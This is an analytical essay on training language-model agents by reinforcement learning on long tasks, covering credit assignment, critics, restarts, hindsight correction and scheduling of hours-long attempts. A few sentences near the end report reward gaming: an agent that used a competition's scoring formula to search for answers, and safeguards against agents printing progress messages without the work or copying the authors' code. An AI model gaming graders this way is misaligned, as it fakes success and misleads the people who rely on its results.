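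Progress on messy work may be slower than progress on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, though four months at one company is a short record.

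### Which explanations fit

Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, gave three answers to Patel's question. Developers may get far more out of the same processors, mainly by removing mistakes. He mentions a story that an early GPT-4 run added up many small numbers in a format too imprecise to keep a large sum accurate. People are also poor judges of an intelligence close to or above their own, so a slowdown might have escaped notice. Finally, models may have gained traits other than intelligence, such as persistence or familiarity with their tools. When researchers at Apple asked models to solve long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which the player moves discs between pegs one at a time, Goedecke found that the models failed because they declined to try solutions that needed hundreds of moves.

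The second answer is the weakest for tasks with checkable results, though it may still apply to work without an answer key. FrontierMath is scored by counting correct answers, which doesn't require judging a model's intelligence, and scores rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months.

Data from the developers help to locate the gains. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, sets the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a general index of capability:

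| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Most of these gains therefore came from the later stages of training and the longer reasoning those stages made possible, not from better pre-training.

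It is harder to separate the effect of the later training from that of the longer reasoning. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with its reasoning successor, Sonnet 3.7, at equal answer lengths and found a modest improvement. Most of the gain came from Sonnet 3.7's ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without letting them write out any reasoning. Under that restriction, GPT-5.5 reached a horizon of only about three minutes, and the doubling time was about a year. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the gap between three minutes and a working week is only a rough guide, but faster growth does seem to depend on models working at length.

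Reinforcement learning also contributed, because it taught the models to use that length. Checking one's work, trying again after an error and not giving up are small changes in behaviour that help on many tasks. They may therefore take few bits to learn, which would also help to resolve the puzzle about bits. METR's original paper attributed the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. Skills learned on shorter tasks may also have carried over to longer ones. No published experiment separates persistence from intelligence in the leading models, so this part of Goedecke's answer is plausible but untested.

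Another possibility is that developers used more computation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the horizon as a function of training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They assumed that efficiency improves through experiments, which also need computation. Since both the horizon and total research computation had grown at steady exponential rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so if computation grew half as fast, the horizon would too. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, growth in computation slows only from about 2028, so the model would not predict a slowdown in the horizon yet. A horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

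Kaplan's figures count against the idea that ever larger training runs kept progress going, and in favour of better methods, such as the improvements that Epoch AI and Goedecke propose. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Ord gives about 10²⁵ for pre-training in o3's generation, so Anthropic's individual runs need not have grown even tenfold from that level. Developing better methods may still have depended on computation. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Whitfill and colleagues count the computation used for experiments as well as training. Public data do not show how much of the improvement came from new ideas, better training tasks or corrected mistakes.

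AI systems that do AI research have probably also helped, but only recently. METR examined their contribution, with access to internal information, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities advanced about twice as fast after October 2025 as in the 19 months before (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI labour probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check how much AI labour contributed, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that some of the recent speed came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning itself. AI labour cannot be the main reason o1 and o3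 improved so quickly, since OpenAI released both before October 2025.

All these explanations concern tasks where attempts are still fast and a program can often grade the result immediately, so a developer with enough processors can collect thousands of outcomes a day. The absence of a slowdown is therefore evidence that models can learn from very few bits per token, but it is weak evidence about tasks that yield one bit every three months.

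Models have done worse where outcomes are slow or vague. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test, from METR's November update, in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This result fits the view that reinforcement learning needs plentiful, clear outcomes. But a good evaluation is both slow to confirm and hard to define, so the test cannot show which difficulty held the models back.

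## Finding which step mattered in a long episode

A clear pass or fail still applies to the whole episode, not to any one step. Suppose an agent spends 500 steps building an accounting program for the shop. At step 40 it decides to store prices in whole euros, which drops the cents. The remaining 460 steps are competent work, but the program fails its final test because the totals are wrong. A policy gradient with a single reward at the end then discourages all 500 actions, although 499 were sound. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, gives a similar example in which dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty as one wrong tool call at the third turn.

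Averaging over many episodes evens out these unfair penalties, but the longer the episodes, the more of them it takes.

### Why noise grows with the number of steps

A simplified version of the example shows the effect. Assume that every step is a choice between two options, that the policy picks each with a probability of 50%, and that only the choice at step 40 affects the result. Success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the baseline b is ½. A neural network uses the same parameters at every step, so assume too that all 500 choices push on one shared parameter. The update from one episode is then

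(R − b) · (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₅₀₀)

where R is the reward and each u, the gradient term for one choice, is +½ or −½.

At step 40, the right choice contributes ½ × ½ and the wrong one (−½) × (−½), so the signal is a push of +¼ in every episode. The other 499 choices don't affect R, and each pushes by +¼ or −¼ at random. Those pushes sum to zero on average, but the standard deviation of their sum is √499 / 4, or about 5.6, which is 22 times the signal.

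Averaging over N episodes divides the noise by √N, so a 500-step project needs 499 episodes to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. A 50-step project needs only 49. A project ten times as long therefore needs about ten times as many episodes, each with ten times as many steps, which raises the total from 2,450 steps to about 250,000.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) argued more generally, in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, that if the return depends only weakly on each action, the gradient's variance grows almost in proportion to the horizon, because the gradient contains a sum of uncorrelated terms, one per step. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, proved an upper bound of this kind for episodes whose total reward lies between 0 and 1. They also measured the "noise scale", the variance of the gradient divided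 by the squared length of its average. In the accounting example, the noise scale is 499. When they made episodes 40 times as long, from 5 steps to 200, it rose from 13 to 533 (41-fold) in a simulated pendulum task and from 144 to 4,032 (28-fold) in a simulated running task.

Real tasks may not follow the proportion exactly. If many steps affect the result, the signal grows too. Zhang points out that the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the steps' contributions correlate.

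Developers can run the extra episodes when each one takes little time and money. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, using only the final pass-or-fail result. The model completed 86.9% of the tasks in the standard test. Each of the 90 training updates used 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks, for a total of 259,200 episodes. With 8 attempts per task instead of 32, the success rate fell by 16.4 points. If each episode took a week, 1,000 copies running in parallel would need about five years to complete all 259,200.

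### Discounting and its price

Discounting later rewards reduces the noise, but at γ = 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of its value, so a profit of €10,000 would count as 43 cents.

In the accounting example, the failure comes 460 steps after the mistake, so discounting reduces the penalty's weight at step 40 to about 0.01, while the last few actions receive almost the full penalty. Discounting shrinks the noise much less than the signal, so the number of episodes needed for the signal to equal the noise rises from 499 to about 520,000. If the decisive choice had come at step 490, discounting would have reduced that number to about 60.

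Discounting is therefore useful when consequences follow quickly. Salimans and colleagues call it critical to the success of reinforcement learning on Atari games, but warn that it biases the gradient when actions have long-lasting effects. Dropping the cents might save work at step 41 but ruin the program at step 500. A heavily discounted update could still favour dropping them, and more episodes would not correct the bias.

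One alternative is to vary the policy's parameters instead of its individual actions. The method runs a complete episode with each variant, then moves the parameters towards those of the variants that did best. Its gradient has no sum over steps, so it avoids the noise that sum adds. However, on most Atari games it needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match a standard algorithm.

### Horizon-free theory

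The variance argument concerns one way of learning, but theorists have also studied whether long horizons are hard for every method. Jiang and Agarwal pointed out in 2018 that a fair comparison has to cap the total reward per episode, for instance at 1. Otherwise a longer task looks harder simply because its total reward can be larger.

Under that condition, *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), by Wang and colleagues, proved that the number of episodes needs to grow only with the cube of the logarithm of the horizon. Going from 500 steps to 5,000 would multiply it by about 2.6. The algorithm was too slow to be practical. Zhang, Ji and Du found an efficient one with a logarithmic dependence in 2021, and their *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) removed the horizon from the bound altogether. Zhou,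 Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, improved the result further. They bound the regret, which is the total reward that the agent loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

√(SAK) + S⁸A³

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For large K the first term dominates, and it matches the best possible result for tasks with a single decision.

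These results are possible because a longer episode also provides more information. If an action in a given state always has the same chances of leading to each next state, 500 steps provide 500 observations of how the environment works. The algorithms learn from all of these observations, while the variance argument is about learning from the final reward alone, so the results don't contradict it.

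However, its assumptions are far from a language model's situation. The results cover "tabular" problems, which have few enough states to list in a table. A language model's state is the whole record of its work so far, which almost never repeats exactly. The results also assume that the environment follows the same rules at every step. Zhou and colleagues note that if the rules can change between steps, some dependence on the horizon is generally unavoidable.

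Even with only 10 states and 2 actions, the second term of the newest bound is 800 million. An agent can lose at most 1 per episode, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has run hundreds of millions of episodes. The 2021 bound is more useful here because its corresponding term is only about 1,200 for a 500-step task. Neither bound is guaranteed to hold for large networks.

### Learned value functions

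Practical methods also try to use what happens during an episode. A value function, or critic, predicts the final reward from any point in the episode. If it predicts a 60% chance of success before step 40 and a 5% chance afterwards, the method blames step 40 for the drop. Steps that leave the prediction unchanged get neither credit nor blame. The training program can fit the critic on the same episodes as the policy by moving each prediction towards the next one and the last prediction towards the actual result.

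A critic can attribute a failure only to a mistake it can detect. For its prediction to drop at step 40, its training data would probably need to include other projects that failed because of rounded prices. An inaccurate critic pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and larger batches do not fix that. Designers can give the actual outcome more weight and the predictions less, but this brings back some of the noise.

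Wei and colleagues tested the trade-off on a language model that completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, for up to 64 turns. With a critic, 128 episodes per update worked about as well as 512 without one, and the run took 91 processor-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 episodes per update, the critic no longer improved the results. The critic therefore helped most when episodes were scarce, which is encouraging for slow tasks. But it had access to the grading tests and the target state, and it had already been trained for 250 updates on 64 trajectories each. Each setting was also run only once.

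A critic is harder to train when results depend partly on chance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small language models on simple games and found that a critic made training more stable in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle without randomness. In Frozen Lake, where moves have random results, training was more stable without a critic, probably because the value of a position there is hard to estimate. A critic for a shop would face the same problem and have only four quarters a year to learn from.

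### Restarting from an intermediate state

The developer can judge step 40 more directly by restoring the project as it was after step 39, running several continuations with each option and comparing the results. If six of eight continuations that keep the cents succeed and none of the eight that drop them do, the choice at step 40 clearly mattered. This takes 16 partial episodes instead of hundreds of complete ones, but the developer has to know which step to test, because running eight continuations from every step would take 4,000 partial episodes.

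*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) has the model choose where to restart. The model reads one of its failed solutions, picks the step it judges to be the first faulty one, and writes several new continuations from just before it. Training then updates the model only on the text after the restart. On programming problems, the model learned two to three times as fast this way as with the group-relative method or with restarts at random steps. The paper also proves that a perfect detector of improvable states would reduce the samples needed by a factor of 1/p², where p is the share of visited states in which a clearly better action exists. If p is one in ten, that is a hundredfold reduction, though the model's own detection is less reliable than the proof assumes.

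Restarts also avoid repeating the first part of the task. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) compares the costs of K attempts:

separate attempts: K × (Cₚ + C_c)
restarts from one point: Cₚ + K × C_c

Here Cₚ is the cost of the shared beginning and C_c that of a continuation. For eight attempts at the accounting project, restarting before step 40 reduces the total from 4,000 steps to about 3,700, while restarting before step 400 reduces it to about 1,200. Restarting therefore saves the least for early mistakes, which make credit assignment hardest. If the project lasts a week, the agent also has to wait for the first attempt to fail and then almost another week for continuations from an early step.

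### Comparing attempts turn by turn

Sometimes different attempts reach the same state without any restart. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced a method, GiGPO, that finds such states among several attempts at one task and compares the actions taken there. Each action's advantage is the usual one for the whole episode plus a weighted one for the step:

A = A_episode + ω · A_step

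This needs no additional episodes. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, more than 65% of states occurred in more than one attempt.

Such matches are rarer in a 500-step project, because two attempts that make different early choices soon have different files. Looser matching can also mislead, because states with the same description can differ in how much progress came before them, as *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) notes. For example, two shops with identical shelves are in different positions if only one has already ordered next week's stock.

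### Correcting chosen steps in hindsight

A model can also read the record of a failed episode and work out what it should have done. Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-SD*, turned this into a training method with three stages:

1. The model reads the complete record and names up to three steps that contributed to the failure, with a short correction for each.
2. A slowly updated copy of the model sees the history up to one of those steps, together with the correction, and assigns probabilities to possible actions.
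3. Training moves the original model, which sees the history without the correction, towards those probabilities. It leaves all other steps alone.

At step 40, the correction might be "store prices in cents". The model then learns what to do instead, whereas a low reward would only make its original choice less likely.

The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model on AppWorld and on BFCL v3, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly over several turns. The reinforcement-learning and hindsight methods each had four attempts per task. The table gives average success rates in percent.

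| Method | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.94 | 5.98 |
| Group-relative method, final reward only | 31.56 | 7.49 |
| Feedback on every turn | 28.28 | 7.65 |
| Hindsight applied to the whole episode | 30.78 | 9.74 |
| HINT-SD, first faulty step only | 36.25 | 16.54 |
| HINT-SD, up to three steps | 41.88 | 18.46 |

HINT-SD also took 37 seconds per training step, compared with 85 for feedback on every turn. A separate test by Yeo and colleagues supports the idea that the placement of a correction matters. Giving the model a correction at the start of a new BFCL attempt raised its success rate by 2.68 points, while replaying the failed attempt and inserting the same correction just before the faulty step raised it by 8.67 points.

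The small number of attempts probably explains part of the advantage over the group-relative method. At a success rate of 6%, only about 22% of groups of four contain a success, and HINT-SD can also learn from the groups without one. Its scores on AppWorld are still far below those of Pu and colleagues, who used a larger model and many more attempts. The experiment suggests that hindsight can help a model learn more from a few episodes, but doesn't show that it can replace large numbers of them.

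It is less clear whether the method would find the mistake in the accounting project. The faulty steps in BFCL came at turn 5 on average, and 58% of them were explicit errors, such as a function call that failed. Dropping the cents produces no error message, and its effect appears 460 steps later. A model reviewing an episode in hindsight can also mistake bad luck for a bad decision. If roadworks ruin the shop's quarter, the model may correct a sensible order.

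### Which methods need a reset

| Method | What the developer must be able to repeat |
|---|---|
| Learned value function | Nothing |
| Hindsight correction of chosen steps | Nothing |
| Turn-by-turn comparison | The start of the task |
| Restarts | The chosen intermediate state |

Restarts are easy when the state is text, and software projects can often use snapshots. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) describes another option, resetting the task and replaying the recorded actions. This works only if the same actions always have the same effects and the developer can also reset everything outside the agent. Actions with irreversible effects, such as a month of sales or a medical treatment, remain an unsolved problem.

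On slow real tasks, people therefore often have to rely on value functions and hindsight, neither of which tests what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Zhang proves that a record of observations, actions and outcomes can be too little to show even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose the shop's agent orders extra lemonade only when customers mention a coming fair, and nobody records those conversations. If every quarter ends in a profit, the records are equally consistent with the extra orders having prevented losses in bad quarters and with their having reduced profits in good ones.

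## Training on software tasks that run for hours

Irreversible actions are not a problem in software projects, because each attempt can use a fresh copy. Several teams have trained language models this way on tasks that take hours per attempt. Alibaba's *QwenGyre* describes the engineering in the most detail. In its main task, an agent reads a specification and builds a complete code repository to match it, which takes hundreds of exchanges between the model and the computer and around a million tokens.

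### Why slow attempts leave processors idle

In Alibaba's tests with a 122-billion-parameter model, an attempt lasted 1.93 hours on average. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the group-relative method can compare them only after all 16 have finished. The slowest of the 16 took 2.96 hours on average, and at least four hours for roughly one task in ten.

An update used 32 such groups. As their attempts finished, the processors that generate the model's text had less and less work, but training could not start until the last results arrived. *TIDE* (2026) found that this kind of waiting wastes up to 30% of processor-hours.

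Developers usually assign processors to running attempts and training in one of two ways. With fixed pools, some processors run attempts while the others train. The training processors are often idle because collecting a batch takes much longer than training on it. With a shared pool, every processor runs attempts and then every processor trains, so none can start training until the slowest attempt ends.

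With the fixed arrangement, the run took 7.7% longer when Alibaba's team moved 8 of 32 machines from training to attempts. Attempts tend to finish in clusters, for instance when many reach the same time limit, and the smaller training pool took longer to work through each cluster. That delayed both the next version of the policy and the next attempts.

### Moving processors between attempts and training

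*QwenGyre* divides the machines into cells, each of which can run attempts or train. A scheduler counts the attempts that have not finished, including those still in the queue. A cell may switch to training once

unfinished attempts ≤ places in the cells running attempts − places in one cell

In the test with eight cells of four machines each, every cell had room for 144 attempts, or 1,152 in all. The first cell could leave when 1,008 attempts remained and the second when 864 remained, provided enough groups had finished to give them work.

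When a cell switches to training, the attempts it was serving continue without interruption. Each agent works inside a harness, the software that runs a model's tools, stores its work and manages its context. Alibaba used Claude Code, a commercial harness that its training program cannot pause, so an unanswered request could make an attempt stall and fail for reasons unrelated to the model's decisions. To prevent this, a relay between the harness and the model redirects requests to another cell, while the agent's files stay where they are. A cell takes about 8.5 seconds to switch to training and 3.5 seconds to switch back.

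The first cell to switch holds the master copy of the parameters. Cells that switch later copy these parameters, process whichever finished groups are waiting, and send their contributions to the first cell, which combines them into a single update. So training on a batch can begin before all its groups have finished.

Alibaba compared several arrangements on the same 32 machines, with an average staleness of 1.5 updates:

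| Arrangement | Hours for 12 updates |
|---|---|
| Fixed pools, 16 machines each | 25.1 |
| Fixed pools, training starts as groups finish | 22.2 |
| Shared pool that switches all at once | 23.2 |
| Shared pool of 28 machines plus 4 that only run attempts, training starts as groups finish | 19.2 |
| Eight cells that switch separately, training starts as groups finish | 16.1 |

The best arrangement updated the model every 1.34 hours, less time than an average attempt took. This was possible because successive batches overlapped, as the time formula allows when some staleness is acceptable.

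Alibaba then trained its largest model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, on four cells of 48 machines. The 48 updates took 75.4 hours, compared with 134.6 hours with fixed pools and 91.5 with a shared pool. The time saved over the shared pool was small, probably because many attempts ended close to the time limit and few cells could switch early. The model's score on a repository-building benchmark rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. Training scores were similar under all three arrangements, so the scheduler saved time without improving what the model learned from each update.

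It is unclear how many attempts that gain required. With the standard batch of 512 attempts per update, the larger run would have made 24,576 attempts. It could run only 384 at a time over 75.4 hours, which allows an average of less than 1.2 hours per attempt, yet 61% of the tasks with complete timing records had an attempt that lasted at least four hours. The run therefore probably used smaller batches.

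### Scoring work that is not finished

A time limit stops a few stuck attempts from holding up everything else, but unfinished attempts then need a score. If they all scored zero, a nearly complete repository would count the same as an empty folder. *QwenGyre* instead scores whatever files the agent has left behind. During training on the repository task, a separate model scored them using independently written tests. About 6% of the smaller model's attempts ran out of time in the harness and still contributed to learning.

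The software also distinguishes a score of zero from a missing score. If the grader crashes, the software reruns it on the same files. If there is still no valid score by a final deadline, the software discards the attempt so that the model isn't penalized for a grading fault. This happened to fewer than 1% of the smaller model's attempts. The larger model's slowest attempts hit the final deadline much more often, even though Alibaba had extended the limit.

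*TAILROLL* (2026) ends the slowest attempts once enough of the group has finished. Together with better balancing of work between processors, this shortened each training step by 21–22% without lowering the reward in long runs. However, on tasks where the better method takes longer, it could remove the attempts from which the model has most to learn.

### Turning a branching attempt into training data

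After several hours, the record of an attempt spans more than one conversation. When the text gets too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. The agent also gives parts of the work to sub-agents, which are copies of the model with their own instructions and history.

Alibaba's team traced one attempt in which an agent built a data-analysis package in Python. The model received 636 requests, and the record split into ten branches, three from the main agent and seven from its sub-agents. One sub-agent stopped partway, and the main agent had to start the sub-agent's job again. Joining the branches into one text would train the model on replies that follow messages it had not seen when it wrote those replies. Copying each branch in full would repeat the shared beginnings and increase the number of messages from 1,347 to 1,716.

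The software handles such a record in four steps:

1. It stores the record as a tree, in which branches share their common beginning.
2. It marks the text that the model wrote during the attempt. Instructions and tool results serve only as context.
3. It selects up to five branches. The main agent's work comes first, followed by its summaries and then the sub-agents' branches.
4. It counts shared text once and averages over all the selected text, so an attempt with many sub-agents carries no more weight than one without.

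When the team kept only one branch per attempt, training scores were lower and the updates were more erratic. Keeping five branches worked as well as keeping all of them, and the training computation took 25% less time. The procedure organises the data but does not solve credit assignment, because every branch receives the advantage of the whole attempt. A sub-agent that did its part well in a failed project is still penalised.

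### Lengthening the time limit in stages

Some tasks take too long for an agent to finish even once per training update. In PaperBench, an agent reads a machine-learning paper, writes the code for it and reruns the experiments, and a judge model scores the result against a detailed list of requirements. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model for this benchmark, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with time limits of two, four and six hours.

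For the imitation stage, they collected thousands of long trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. These were too long for their own model to read at once, so they cut each one into overlapping pieces and started every piece with the task and the notes on the paper. In the reinforcement-learning stages, the program stopped each attempt at the time limit, and the judge scored the code written so far.

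| Stage | Average score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| Baseline with general training | 38.6 |
| After imitation | 55.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| After reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| After reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation accounted for about 17 of the 24 points gained, and reinforcement learning for about 7. Much of the gain from imitation seems to have come from working longer. The baseline worked for about an hour and a half and took 115 turns, whereas the model trained by imitation worked for almost nine hours and took 733. A longer time limit would have made little difference to the baseline, which stopped on its own.

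Imitation came first, when improvement was easier, and Liu and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning without it, so the split does not show that imitation is the better method in general. Imitation also relied on a teacher that scored 69.8, and no such teacher would exist for a task that no model or person has done well. The student's average remained below the teacher's. The final model scored higher than its teacher on 8 of the 20 papers, although a single score on one paper is a noisy measure.

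It is also hard to say how much the longer time limits contributed. The six-hour stage brought the largest improvement of the three, but the model had also had more training by then. Training for the same number of updates with a two-hour limit would separate the two effects.

Equal time limits created a new bottleneck at the judge. Most attempts started and stopped together, so they reached the judge at the same time, and the machines that ran them sat idle while it worked through the queue. Liu and colleagues used this idle time to begin the next round of attempts, and carried unfinished ones over into the following round.

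*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limited the number of steps instead of the hours. It trained an agent that researches questions using web pages and images, and allowed it 25 tool turns at first, then 50 and finally 75. Collecting 512 attempts took 14.8 minutes on average in the first five rounds and 25.3 minutes in the later ones. A separate run that allowed 75 turns from the start did no better early on than with 25, and its results later got worse. That run also used a teacher model's guidance for longer than the main run, so the turn limit may not have caused the decline.

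### Learning before the whole attempt is over

Machine-learning engineering tasks can provide feedback before they end. An agent in a data-science competition may work for 12 hours, but it runs many experiments along the way, and each produces a score. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi et al., 2026) groups the decisions between one experimental result and the next, and gives each group its own reward. The reward ranges from −1 for an error caused by the model to about 2 for a gold-medal result, with a small bonus or deduction depending on whether the score improved. The training program can update the policy as soon as an experiment finishes, while the agent continues the same project.

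In the time formula, L becomes the duration of one experiment. Du and colleagues' model won medals on 72.7% of attempts at 22 competitions, up from 37.9% before training, but that gain came from two rounds of imitation as well as reinforcement learning. The reward may also discourage useful experiments, since an agent that spends an hour ruling out a bad idea gets a low score for it even if the discovery helps later.

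A developer can also reuse the early part of a failed attempt. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saved a copy of the virtual machine's disk after every turn of a programming task, storing only what had changed. After a failure, the model used the test results to choose which saved point to restart from. The paper trained a 27-billion-parameter model this way and compared the method with ordinary group-relative training on the same tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

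| Benchmark | Before training | Group-relative method | With saved states |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7 | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| DeepSWE | 37.2 | 33.6 | 40.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4 | 39.3 | 64.0 |

Each training step took 2.28 hours instead of 3.77. Training on long attempts can also make a model worse, as the ordinary method did on two of the three benchmarks.

Returning to an earlier state provided only part of the benefit. In a separate test without training, another model solved 85.8% of the DeepSWE tasks when it could go back and also received a suggested first action, based on the failed tests. When it could go back but received no suggestion, it solved 49.6%, not much more than the 42.5% it solved in single attempts. The method requires an environment whose whole state can be saved to disk. The agents were not allowed to leave programs running in the background,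 because a saved disk would not include them.

### Why quick actions gain an unfair advantage

When actions differ in duration, training can favour the quick ones just because their results arrive sooner. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, observed this with a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote programs for data-science competitions. Each action was a complete program that might run for a second or for hours. On a text-classification task, the agent soon wrote almost nothing but simple logistic regressions that finished in under a second, even though slower programs would have scored higher.

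They explain the effect with a count. If the policy chooses action x with probability π(x) and the action takes time Δt, then a training period of length T yields about

π(x) × T / Δt

results from it. Suppose that the policy writes a one-minute program 30% of the time and a ten-minute program 30% of the time, and that the rest crash. In 100 minutes, the formula gives 30 results from the quick program and 3 from the slow one. If the quick program has an advantage of 0.1 and the slow one has an advantage of 0.5, their total contributions to the update are 3 and 1.5. The policy then moves more strongly towards the quick program, although the slow one is five times as good by this measure.

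The correction multiplies each result by its duration:

update = average of Δt × advantage × ∇ log π(a | s)

The contributions in the example become 3 and 15, which restores the ratio of one to five. In practice, the program divides each duration by the average for the batch, so that a very slow action does not cause an extreme update.

The count applies only if a fixed share of the machines always works on each kind of program. If every machine instead picks a new program at random when it finishes the last one, the long-run numbers of results match the policy's probabilities, and weighting by duration would favour slow programs. The bias then arises because slow programs exceed the time limit, or because the training program fills its batch with whichever results arrive first. A developer needs to know which of these is happening before choosing a correction.

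With the correction, the agent found slower but better methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The average running time still fell during training. Yang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but a time limit would have this effect, because runs that are cut off return no result to weight.

They also gave partial credit for completed steps. A second copy of the model, which training did not change, inserted messages into each program that would print when the program had loaded the data, built a model and so on. A program that failed completely received −10, and each message that printed added 0.1. The copy had to be separate because the agent could otherwise have learned to print the messages without doing the work. Partial credit made learning faster, and without it some runs never produced a valid program.

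After one to three days of training per competition, the small model beat the larger models it was compared with on 8 of 12 competitions. Its average result was 22% better than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024. But the comparison favours the trained model, because it received its score on the test data as a reward throughout training and the larger models did not.

The bias is likely to matter more on slower tasks. If a shop's agent saw the results of a price cut within a day but those of a new supplier only after a month, an update computed from the first results to arrive would include many price cuts and hardly any new suppliers. Discarding unfinished attempts or stopping the slowest attempts in a group can cause the same bias.

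### What made these runs possible

All of these systems could start many identical copies of a task. Software scored the attempts, sometimes using another language model rather than a fixed test. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained under the same conditions on command-line tasks that could take 300 or more tool calls, with each task's own checking program providing the reward.

Automatic graders have weaknesses too. The judge used to train the paper-replication model gave GPT-5 a score of 60.7, compared with 52.3 from the benchmark's official judge. The two judges ranked three models in the same order, but three is a small sample. The team also had to block access to the original authors' code, which an agent could otherwise have copied. In one of the data-science competitions, the agent used the scoring formula to search for answers instead of training a model.

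Office work can meet these conditions if a developer simulates the people involved. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a simulated travel-support desk at Microsoft, where a program plays the customer and a check of the booking records provides the reward. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning, the model completed 107 of 507 benchmark tasks correctly in all 20 attempts, up from 38. Real customers may behave differently from the simulated ones.

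Better scheduling cannot make up for much longer attempts. The largest speed-up in Alibaba's tests was 1.85-fold, but a week-long attempt is 87 times as long as the 1.93-hour average.

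## Making tasks shorter and relying on transfer

A developer could avoid week-long attempts if the skills an agent learns on short tasks carried over to long ones. The horizon length hypothesis in AI forecasting is that the training an agent needs grows with the length of the task. The essay *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* finds the experimental evidence inconclusive and argues that such transfer can save so much training that the hypothesis gives poor estimates. How much transfer to expect depends first on how errors accumulate.

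### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes H steps with probability p^H, so its success rate falls to s after

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. The last column of the table applies this to the 910 decisions of a quarter in the shop.

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Chance of completing 910 steps |
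|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 40% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 91% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that small gains in accuracy per step can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes, even though they look like slowing progress on short tests. Under the formula, the error rate per step only has to keep halving for the time horizon to double steadily, as METR's does.

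Short tasks are also an efficient way to practise single steps. If each step is 99.9% reliable, the pass-or-fail result of one 693-step run provides 1 bit of information. Splitting about the same number of steps into 69 ten-step tasks provides about 5.6 bits, and each failure narrows the search for the mistake to ten steps.

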